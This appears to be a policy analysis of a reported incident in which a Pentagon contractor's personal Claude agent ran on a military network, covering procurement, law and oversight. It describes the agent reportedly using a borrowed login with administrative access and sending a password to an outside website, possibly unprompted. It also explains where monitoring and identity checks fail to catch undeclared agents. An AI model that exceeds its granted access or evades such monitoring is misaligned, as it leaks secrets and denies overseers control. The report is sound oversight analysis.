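- On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, effective 2 April, against the section 3252 designation and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted. She counted the chief information officer's memo among the documents that made up that designation, so it is debatable how much of the memo still applied over the summer.
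- On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the designation stayed in place while the California injunction blocked the wider government ban. It has been in force ever since.

If the agent ran in May and June, for example, the worker could argue that a court had blocked the memo and that nobody had added the restriction to Accenture's contract. The Pentagon could answer that the section 4713 designation was still in force. But both statutes mainly control what the government and its contractors buy, and neither clearly covers a subscription that an employee bought privately. The outcome would probably depend on Accenture's contract.

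### The choice of vendor and the choice of account

One could object to the worker's reported conduct because the Pentagon had barred Anthropic or because nobody had approved the account, and the two objections are easy to confuse. Changing one detail of the case at a time shows how much each objection matters.

If the worker had used a personal ChatGPT account instead, it would still have been unauthorized and out of the Pentagon's sight, because the department approves particular services, not everything a company sells. The objection to the vendor would not have applied, since the Pentagon is giving ChatGPT and Grok to a workforce of more than 3 million, according to eWeek. An OpenAI agent with the same login and internet access could also have sent the password to the same website.

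If the worker had used Claude through a government-authorized service in the second half of 2025, that could have met both objections, although giving an agent a person's login would still have been a problem. Once it took effect, the bar would have forbidden the same arrangement, even though the department had earlier judged the service secure enough for CUI. Administrators would at least have had some control over the service, and might have noticed the agent in less than two months.

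The danger WIRED's sources described came from the unapproved account and the access the worker gave the agent. Using Claude may also have violated the Pentagon's bar on Anthropic, depending on the dates and the contract. The worker had no permission to connect a personal account, and a win for Anthropic at its rehearing would not change that. Even if the Pentagon wins, the bar would not stop another contractor from making the same mistake with a different company's agent.

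## Approved AI tools and the detection of unapproved ones

By the time WIRED published its article, the Pentagon had approved several AI tools for unclassified work, and the worker could probably have logged in to at least one of them. But the department's announcements mostly describe tools for chat and paperwork, while the worker reportedly wanted an agent that could write and deploy code. Earlier in the year, the department had tried to buy coding tools for its developers but cancelled the purchase.

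### GenAI.mil

The department's AI portal, GenAI.mil, opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) promised further models in its announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government followed on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026) explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that all three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the highest level for cloud services that hold sensitive unclassified data. Claude was due to join them, but the dispute over Anthropic's contract terms ended that plan.

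Contractors can use the portal too. Hegseth's launch e-mail called it "available on the desktops of all military personnel, civilians and contractors". Users need a common access card (the department's identity card) and a connection to its nonclassified network, NIPRNet (Lopez, 2025, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*). The worker was reportedly already on NIPRNet, so anyone in that position with a card could have opened Gemini at any point in 2026.

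The portal passed one million unique users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and the department reported more than 1.7 million when it launched Grok. On 24 September, Graham (2026) reported more than two million users in one week in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. If the last two counts are both right, at least 300,000 people used the portal for the first time in under four weeks, just after ChatGPT arrived.

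The initial number of users is less certain. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Under Secretary Emil Michael said the department had just 80,000 AI users in December. But about 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT, an earlier Air Force chatbot that closed on 31 December, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. Michael may have counted only people active at the time, while the NIPRGPT figure looks like a lifetime total.

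These totals don't show how many users write software. ChatGPT Mil mainly offers chat, files, projects and custom versions of the chatbot, and the Department of War describes it as a tool for "document-heavy" work such as planning and logistics. A developer could paste in some code, ask for a correction and copy the answer back by hand, which would be Level 0 or 1 on Code.mil's scale of autonomy.

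CDAO (2026) counted hundreds of thousands of agents on the portal by late June, but an agent can be simple. One of Vincent's examples of a repeatable task for ChatGPT Mil is filling out travel forms, which is much simpler than setting up cloud servers with administrative access.

### The cancelled purchase of coding tools

On 19 February 2026 Army Contracting Command, acting for CDAO, asked companies to propose AI coding tools for the whole department by 6 March in a notice titled *AI-Enabled Software Development Coding Capabilities* (2026). It wanted mature commercial products that could help developers inside a code editor or at the command line, in an environment cleared for Impact Level 5, and expected tens of thousands to 100,000 users. Claude Code is a product of this general type, but its ordinary commercial version lacks that clearance.

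The office sought coding tools for up to 100,000 people, which implies that its developers do not have them as standard. On 20 April it cancelled the call "in its entirety" without giving a reason in the notice. No replacement is known, so the developers appear to still lack standard tools.

Some teams had their own arrangements:

- Air Force developers were using AI coding assistants to modernize software that was decades old, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.
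- An Army research team had a cloud environment for coding with AI agents at Impact Level 5. AWS, which supplies the cloud service, says this cut the time for critical software delivery processes by up to 75 percent. That is a vendor's figure for its own product.
- The Army's workspace for large language models, built by the company Ask Sage, opened in May 2025. A month later the Pentagon paid another $10 million to extend it to combatant commands and headquarters offices, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025).

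In December 2025, the Department of the Air Force's *AI-Powered Software Development and Modernization* (2025) asked companies, for market research only, what they could offer in AI-assisted and "fully autonomous" coding.

The tools a developer could lawfully use in 2026 therefore depended heavily on which office ran the project. Nobody has reported whether the worker's project had an approved coding tool.

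Contractors also license AI tools for their own networks. Deloitte's *AI-Enabled Development Playbook*, a guide for staff on the firm's Army account, gives everyone GitHub Copilot and either OpenAI's Codex or Claude Code. Claude Code is limited to staff who already have a license, because the firm is issuing no new ones. Staff must do every step on a company laptop connected to the company's private network, and a person must review all AI-written code. The guide is undated, so it is unclear whether Deloitte wrote these rules before or after WIRED's article. The rules cover only Deloitte's network, and a Deloitte license would not by itself permit anyone to run an agent on NIPRNet or give it the Army's non-public files, which DoWI 8430.01 keeps out of unapproved services.

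### Whether slow approval pushes people to personal accounts

Anyone with a credit card can subscribe to Claude Code in a few minutes, but ChatGPT Mil took months to arrive. The Pentagon began work on it in February 2026, and an OpenAI official said in June that it would probably arrive in early July. It arrived on 31 August, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Grok took longer, since officials had signed the Grok agreement around December.

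A former defense official who took part in such tests called the process "arduous". Staff have to find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask of it. While the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) builds the environment, the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could break in or the model could escape. These precautions are sensible, and the department probably could not complete them all in a week.

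Hegseth told the workforce that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day". A developer who is under orders to use AI, and under the commercial pressure that Matt Triner described to WIRED, has a motive to use unapproved tools if the only approved one is a chat window. This is part of the case for GenAI.mil, which SecureWorld (2026) describes as a way to use commercial AI without sending sensitive data through consumer tools.

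The argument is plausible, but the public facts don't show that it explains this incident. Nobody has said that the worker asked for an approved tool and got tired of waiting. An approved tool might not have helped either. The worker reportedly gave the agent administrative access to a live system. An authorized agent would probably have had tighter limits, and someone who found those limits annoying might have used the personal account anyway.

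Approved tools could also make matters worse, according to Michael Aaron Cody's *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, an opinion piece that Foreign Policy In Focus published before WIRED's article. Cody argues that people grow careless with a tool they use all day, and cites research finding that users often disclose more to conversational AI than to other people or to questionnaires, especially when the system feels anonymous and nonjudgmental. In Cody's view, training can reduce the risk but cannot make the behavior of millions of people predictable over years of routine use. Cody compares them with the military enthusiasts who posted restricted documents on the forums of the video game *War Thunder* to win arguments about weapons.

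Cody's evidence is about what people tell an AI system. It doesn't show that using Gemini at work makes someone more likely to open a private Claude account, and an approved tool at least keeps careless disclosures inside a system the department controls. Both arguments could be right. The portal may draw some people away from private accounts while making others less careful about what they share. The department could test this by counting connections from NIPRNet to consumer AI services before and after December 2025.

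Unapproved use of AI tools appears to be common in offices. In June 2026, *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that 66 percent of office workers admitted to secretly using AI tools their employers had banned. This was not a survey of government staff or defense contractors, and people on restricted military networks face closer monitoring and harsher penalties, so their rate may be much lower. The 66 percent could also include people who only asked a chatbot to tidy up an e-mail, which is far less serious than giving an agent a password. Still, the Pentagon has more than 3 million personnel, so if one in a hundred used a banned tool, that would be more than 30,000 people.

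### How an unapproved agent should come to light

A software inventory lists the programs on each computer so that administrators can check them against the approved ones. Claude Code should stand out on a computer that the department manages, but it is easier to miss when installed as an add-on. Deloitte's guide has staff install it as an extension to the code editor VS Code, and an inventory that records the editor but not its extensions would show nothing unusual. An inventory also covers only the machines that report to it. If the worker ran the agent on a private laptop, or on one of the cloud servers that it reportedly set up, the department's inventory may never have included that machine.

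Continuous monitoring means constantly collecting records of logins, commands and network traffic and checking them for unusual activity. Encryption hides the text that Claude Code exchanges with its model, but the destination is often visible, and repeated traffic from a restricted system to an AI company is a strong clue that someone is using an unapproved tool.

A network can also block the destination. According to Deloitte's guide, staff who are sent to a redirect screen by claude.ai do not yet have access. Blocking gets harder once some people have permission, because personal and company accounts can use the same website and the filter must tell them apart. The Pentagon's position became simpler in September, when its period for removing Anthropic's products ended. After that, traffic from NIPRNet to Claude should have been rare enough to investigate, though the agent may have stopped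 by then.

The reported transfer to a third-party website would be harder to spot because developers' tools routinely contact outside sites to fetch code, and a password is only a few characters long. Monitoring software can search outgoing text for known secrets, but only if it can read the traffic.

Identity is the hardest part of the problem, because an agent that uses a person's login looks like that person. The usual remedy is to give each agent its own identity, with narrow permissions and a named person responsible for it. Reviewers can then tell from the logs which actions the agent took.

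That works well for agents that people declare. Administrators have to find undeclared ones through indirect signs, such as an unfamiliar device, commands at four in the morning, or a pace of work that no person could keep up. These signs produce false alarms because developers have long run automated scripts under their own accounts.

A system can also require users to insert their identity card again before a risky step, such as creating a server. An agent cannot insert a card, but its user can log in once and leave the session open, or create an access token, a string of characters that stands in for a password. Deloitte's guide tells developers to stop repeated sign-in requests on Windows by creating a token for GitHub, a code-storage service, with "no expiration" and every available permission. The guide warns them never to share the token, but any program that obtains it can act as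 the developer, and the coding agent runs on the same computer.

### DISA's identity prototype

On 6 November, eight days after WIRED's article, DISA asked companies to propose a prototype for a new identity system covering the whole department. The project predates the article, since the Pentagon's chief information officer gave DISA the job in 2025, with a deadline of September 2027, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*. Mitchell does not mention Accenture or AI agents.

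The system would run on both NIPRNet and SIPRNet. It is part of the Pentagon's move to "zero trust", a security approach that checks every request for access, even from users already inside the network. DISA says the existing setup has a fragmented identity directory, and that a service for letting users work across organizational boundaries causes severe delays. The existing setup's older authorization models also prevent it from evaluating users' attributes dynamically.

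Fixing that last weakness could help against a borrowed login, because a system that considers the device and circumstances of each request, as well as the account, might notice when a familiar user starts to behave strangely. DISA also says the system lets the department "know who is on the network at any given time", but a borrowed login can make that information misleading. DISA has restricted access to its list of desired features, so it is not publicly known whether the prototype must distinguish people from agents. Companies had until 30 November to submit proposals, so the prototype could not have affected anything on the network by early December.

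### Training and the Army's own agents

People still have to read the alerts, and the department is short 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000, according to *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026). On 17 November Mark Gorak, a senior official in the chief information officer's organization, said that AI would become "a fundamental requirement in training" for all the department's cybersecurity roles.

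Vincent presents the training as part of an effort to fill those jobs while adversaries use AI to find software flaws and deceive people. She does not link it to the Accenture report. The training could help an analyst recognize an agent's activity in a log, though Gorak did not describe the course in that much detail. The course is for people who defend networks, so it may do little to help a contractor's developer decide whether to connect a private account.

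Army Cyber Command is putting its own AI agents on the network. Task Force Lexington, which began work in April 2026, has planned an entire cyber protection team of agents, including network analysts. The agents train and operate in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, before they work on the Army's part of the department's network. People check their work and retrain them before the next task. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said the command was "treating each one of these agents just like a human operator" and limiting what they could do (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*).

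This is nearly the opposite of the case WIRED described, in which an agent reportedly started with administrative access and nobody in charge of the network knew. The difference may shrink, since Eubank plans to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time." Eubank said none of the command's agents had strayed yet, which is reassuring, but Eubank is responsible for them.

Agents that monitor a network around the clock might also detect an unapproved agent, particularly while the department is short of analysts, but Eubank did not list that among their tasks. The program cannot be a response to WIRED's article, because Eubank spoke on 12 October, 17 days before the article appeared.

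## The Senate bill on AI contractors and the audit of Pentagon AI oversight

Three weeks before WIRED's article, Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Kirsten Gillibrand (D-New York) proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, which would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to disclose their security problems. The bill would probably not have required anyone to report the incident WIRED described, because it covers companies that sell AI to the department, and the worker reportedly brought in an AI tool through a private account.

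### What the bill would require

Vincent described the 18-page bill on 8 October. The defense secretary would have 180 days to issue regulations for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. Those companies would have to tell the department about:

- their security policies and practices for their models
- who has access to the training process and to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it
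- suspected incidents with a material effect on the technology's security, integrity or availability, and any unauthorized access, theft or sabotage
- past occasions when a model evaded its safeguards, took autonomous action without a prompt or behaved in some other "concerning" way

At least once every 90 days, each company would have to certify that its information was still accurate and complete.

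A company would have 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights. It would have seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model, counted from when it discovered that the issue was material. If a company noticed on 1 March that its agent had leaked a customer's password, but didn't conclude until 20 March that this was material, its report would be due on 27 March. Under the existing defense clause on cyber incidents, by contrast, the 72 hours probably keep running while a contractor is still deciding.

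Banks told Vincent that the bill would help the Pentagon "stop insider threats" while adversaries try to steal American technology. Gillibrand was concerned that the department is deploying powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails". The bill relies on the Pentagon's buying power, so Congress could pass it without first agreeing on rules for the whole AI industry. But a company with no Pentagon contract has little reason to comply.

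There is no known committee or floor vote on the bill. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. If this one does, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, unless they get its text into another bill first. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the regulations would not be due until late June 2027.

### Whether it would reach Accenture or Anthropic

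Accenture would meet the $100 million threshold only if its work counts as an AI deal. Its task order for the War Data Platform is easily large enough, but lawyers could argue about how much of that work is AI.

An earlier Gillibrand bill, S. 4656, gives some idea of which contractors the Senate might cover. The draft from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) counts a contract to host or integrate an AI system for the department, which is the kind of work Accenture does, as a "covered contract". But the official text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, defines a "covered contractor" as an entity that "develops or provides a frontier artificial intelligence model" to the department, where "frontier" means among the most advanced. An integrator that doesn't supply a frontier model could therefore hold a covered contract without being a covered contractor. If the newer bill uses similar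 definitions, it probably doesn't cover Accenture.

Accenture would also be a poor source for most of the required information, because it doesn't control Claude's weights or training. The best argument for including the company is the purpose of the regulations, which is to protect Pentagon systems from risks "arising from the security practices of such contractors". A contractor whose staff can attach private agents to a Pentagon network has a problem with its security practices. Officials could perhaps use that wording to ask how a contractor's own staff use AI, but only if the regulations already covered that contractor.

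The bill may not cover Anthropic. The company's $200 million agreement of 2025 would meet the threshold if the bill counts a contract's maximum value. But the Pentagon has since excluded Anthropic, and in May 2026 it announced AI agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Vincent describes covered companies as those that "have entered into" large AI deals, which taken literally might include a company with an old deal, but the regulations seem more likely to bind only current suppliers.

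Even if the bill's reporting requirements did bind Anthropic, the example Vincent gives for the 72-hour deadline would not apply, because nobody has reported a theft of Claude's weights. If the agent sent the password without the worker asking it to, that might count as an unprompted autonomous action. If so, it could be reportable even if the worker used a personal account, because the bill focuses on models. But Anthropic would have had to notice the event and decide that it revealed a material problem with the model, rather than a user having given it too much access.

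The same reasoning would apply to OpenAI if the worker had used one of its agents, but OpenAI would be more clearly covered because it is a current supplier. So the Pentagon would receive reports about the models it buys, but perhaps none about Claude.

A gap remains for contractors whose employees use another company's AI on government systems. Vincent's account of the bill includes no requirement for these contractors to disclose which AI tools their staff use or to report unapproved ones they find. The threshold would also exclude small contractors, although a programmer at a firm with a $5 million contract could hand over a password just as easily as one at a larger firm.

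### Two proposals that come closer

A June 2026 draft, known as the CITI draft, would create an AI incident reporting program for the Defense Department. The defense secretary would appoint an official to manage the reporting, tracking, analysis and repair of AI incidents, according to Mondaq's *New AI incident reporting program proposed for DOD*. Covered incidents would include events in which an AI system causes unintended harm, or foreseeably could, and events in which it operates outside approved guardrails.

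An agent that sends a password to an outside website fits the first description well, whether or not a hacker was involved. But the draft doesn't make clear who would have to report. It also doesn't define "AI system", so a contractor might argue that the program covers only department-approved systems and not personal accounts, which have no approved guardrails.

The other proposal, from Representative Jackson of Texas, is an amendment to the House's annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026) proposes guidance on insider threats for any contractor that "develops, maintains, or operates" AI systems for the department and has access to them or to related technical information. It sets no minimum contract value and does not require the contractor to have made the model. The guidance would apply to Accenture if it operates even one AI system for the Pentagon.

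The guidance would have to cover vetting, access controls, auditing, monitoring and the detection of unusual activity, all of which bear on the reported incident. But the amendment expressly makes every measure voluntary, so contractors could ignore the guidance. It is also meant to protect sensitive AI systems from spies and disloyal staff, whereas in WIRED's account the AI system itself needed watching. Jackson's text dates from June, and it is unclear whether the House adopted it.

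### The annual defense bill

Congress sets much of the Pentagon's policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. Both versions of the act for fiscal 2027 predate the leak report. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) reached the Senate on 15 June. The House approved its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's.

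Senator Gillibrand's office announced in *Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense Bill* that the Senate committee's version includes provisions to increase oversight of the military's use of AI. Gillibrand did not vote for the bill in committee because she disagreed with its total defense spending. PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, lists a department-wide forecast of AI demand, with briefings to Congress starting in September 2027. That forecast would help with budgets, but it would not show who is running an unapproved agent.

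The previous year's act, which became law on 18 December 2025, already covers some of the AI that the Pentagon and its suppliers use. According to LawAI, a legal research organization, the act's notable provisions include security requirements for buying AI systems and a framework for assessing AI models. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, section 1532 prohibits the department from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea and extends to contractors' use of certain Chinese systems. Congress can therefore restrict the AI tools that contractors choose, but section 1532 does so based on the supplier's country, and Claude's supplier is American.

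The 2027 bill was still open to additions after WIRED's article. On 2 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries wanted lawmakers to extend legal protections, due to expire on 11 December, for companies that share information about cyber threats.

No change to the bill's provisions on AI agents or contractors' use of AI has become public since 29 October, and Congress had not enacted the bill by 6 December. Negotiators from the two chambers usually settle the final text in private, so a late addition might not be known until they release that text.

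Lawmakers proposed safeguards for federal AI agents in November, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on the 18th. The proposal for the review board followed a series of technology outages, and nothing public connects either proposal to Accenture. Safeguards for agents that federal agencies deploy might not cover an agent that a contractor's employee connects without telling anybody.

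### The senators' letter about military AI failures

In September, before the Banks–Gillibrand bill, three Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, asking for investigations into two reported AI failures, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons lead their party on the Senate's intelligence committee, armed services committee and defense appropriations subcommittee, respectively.

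The first failure involved a US strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. In the second, the military called off an operation to intercept a target after Special Operations Command Pacific distributed intelligence that may have contained AI "hallucination", or false information made up by a model. The senators relied on public reports for both and did not independently confirm either.

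They wanted the inspectors general to have unrestricted access and to find out whether there had been other serious failures in AI-assisted targeting unknown to the public. They also criticized a Pentagon strategy that, in their view, treats governance as an obstacle to adopting AI quickly, and accused the department of "harassment" of an AI company. The letter did not name the company, but the description fits Anthropic.

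Inspectors general could do everything the senators asked without examining the Accenture allegations. Both cases in the letter involve wrong information from AI that the military was using on purpose, whereas WIRED's sources described a tool that nobody in the department had approved, and they feared a leak.

### What GAO found in the Pentagon's Responsible AI program

GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon oversees the AI it approves. Its 14 October report covered Responsible AI, the department's program for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that CDAO, the department's AI office, provides guidance, while the military services and agencies do most of the work of carrying it out.

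That arrangement depends on the services and agencies talking to one another. CDAO officials acknowledged that their main forum for doing so, the Responsible AI Working Council, held no meetings from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). They blamed competing priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration could have helped with problems they had during that period. The Air Force, for example, had difficulty getting other organizations' practices while building its own oversight structure. The council has resumed meeting, but it still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

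The office was also understaffed. A 2023 memo authorized ten Responsible AI positions, including an AI ethicist, and CDAO had filled three of them by February 2026. Oliverio (2026) reported the same figure in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. In April, 29 of the program's 64 planned lines of work were incomplete.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025, asking each about one use of AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that seven expected someone to monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, while three did not know. Four of the ten had not identified any operational risks. The survey predates GenAI.mil, and ten cases are too few to represent a department that had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, as GAO cautioned. Still, at least one case involved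 AI agents, and it is not reassuring that some offices had chosen to use an AI system without knowing whether anyone would monitor it.

Full staffing would probably not have prevented the reported incident. The Responsible AI staff assess and test AI that the department intends to use, which would not include an agent on a private account. Finding such an agent is mainly the job of the people who run and defend the network. More oversight staff might have helped indirectly, by getting safe coding tools to developers sooner or by giving the services common rules for agents, but they could also have slowed approvals.

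The program's aims have also changed. Under Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, Responsible AI includes using models free from supplier usage restrictions that may limit lawful military applications. Such restrictions were the issue in the department's dispute with Anthropic.

GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both in an e-mail, although CDAO officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) had already found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce, and GAO's earlier recommendations on that workforce were still open in May 2026. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out those earlier recommendations. It lists the two new recommendations as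 open as well, with no completion date.
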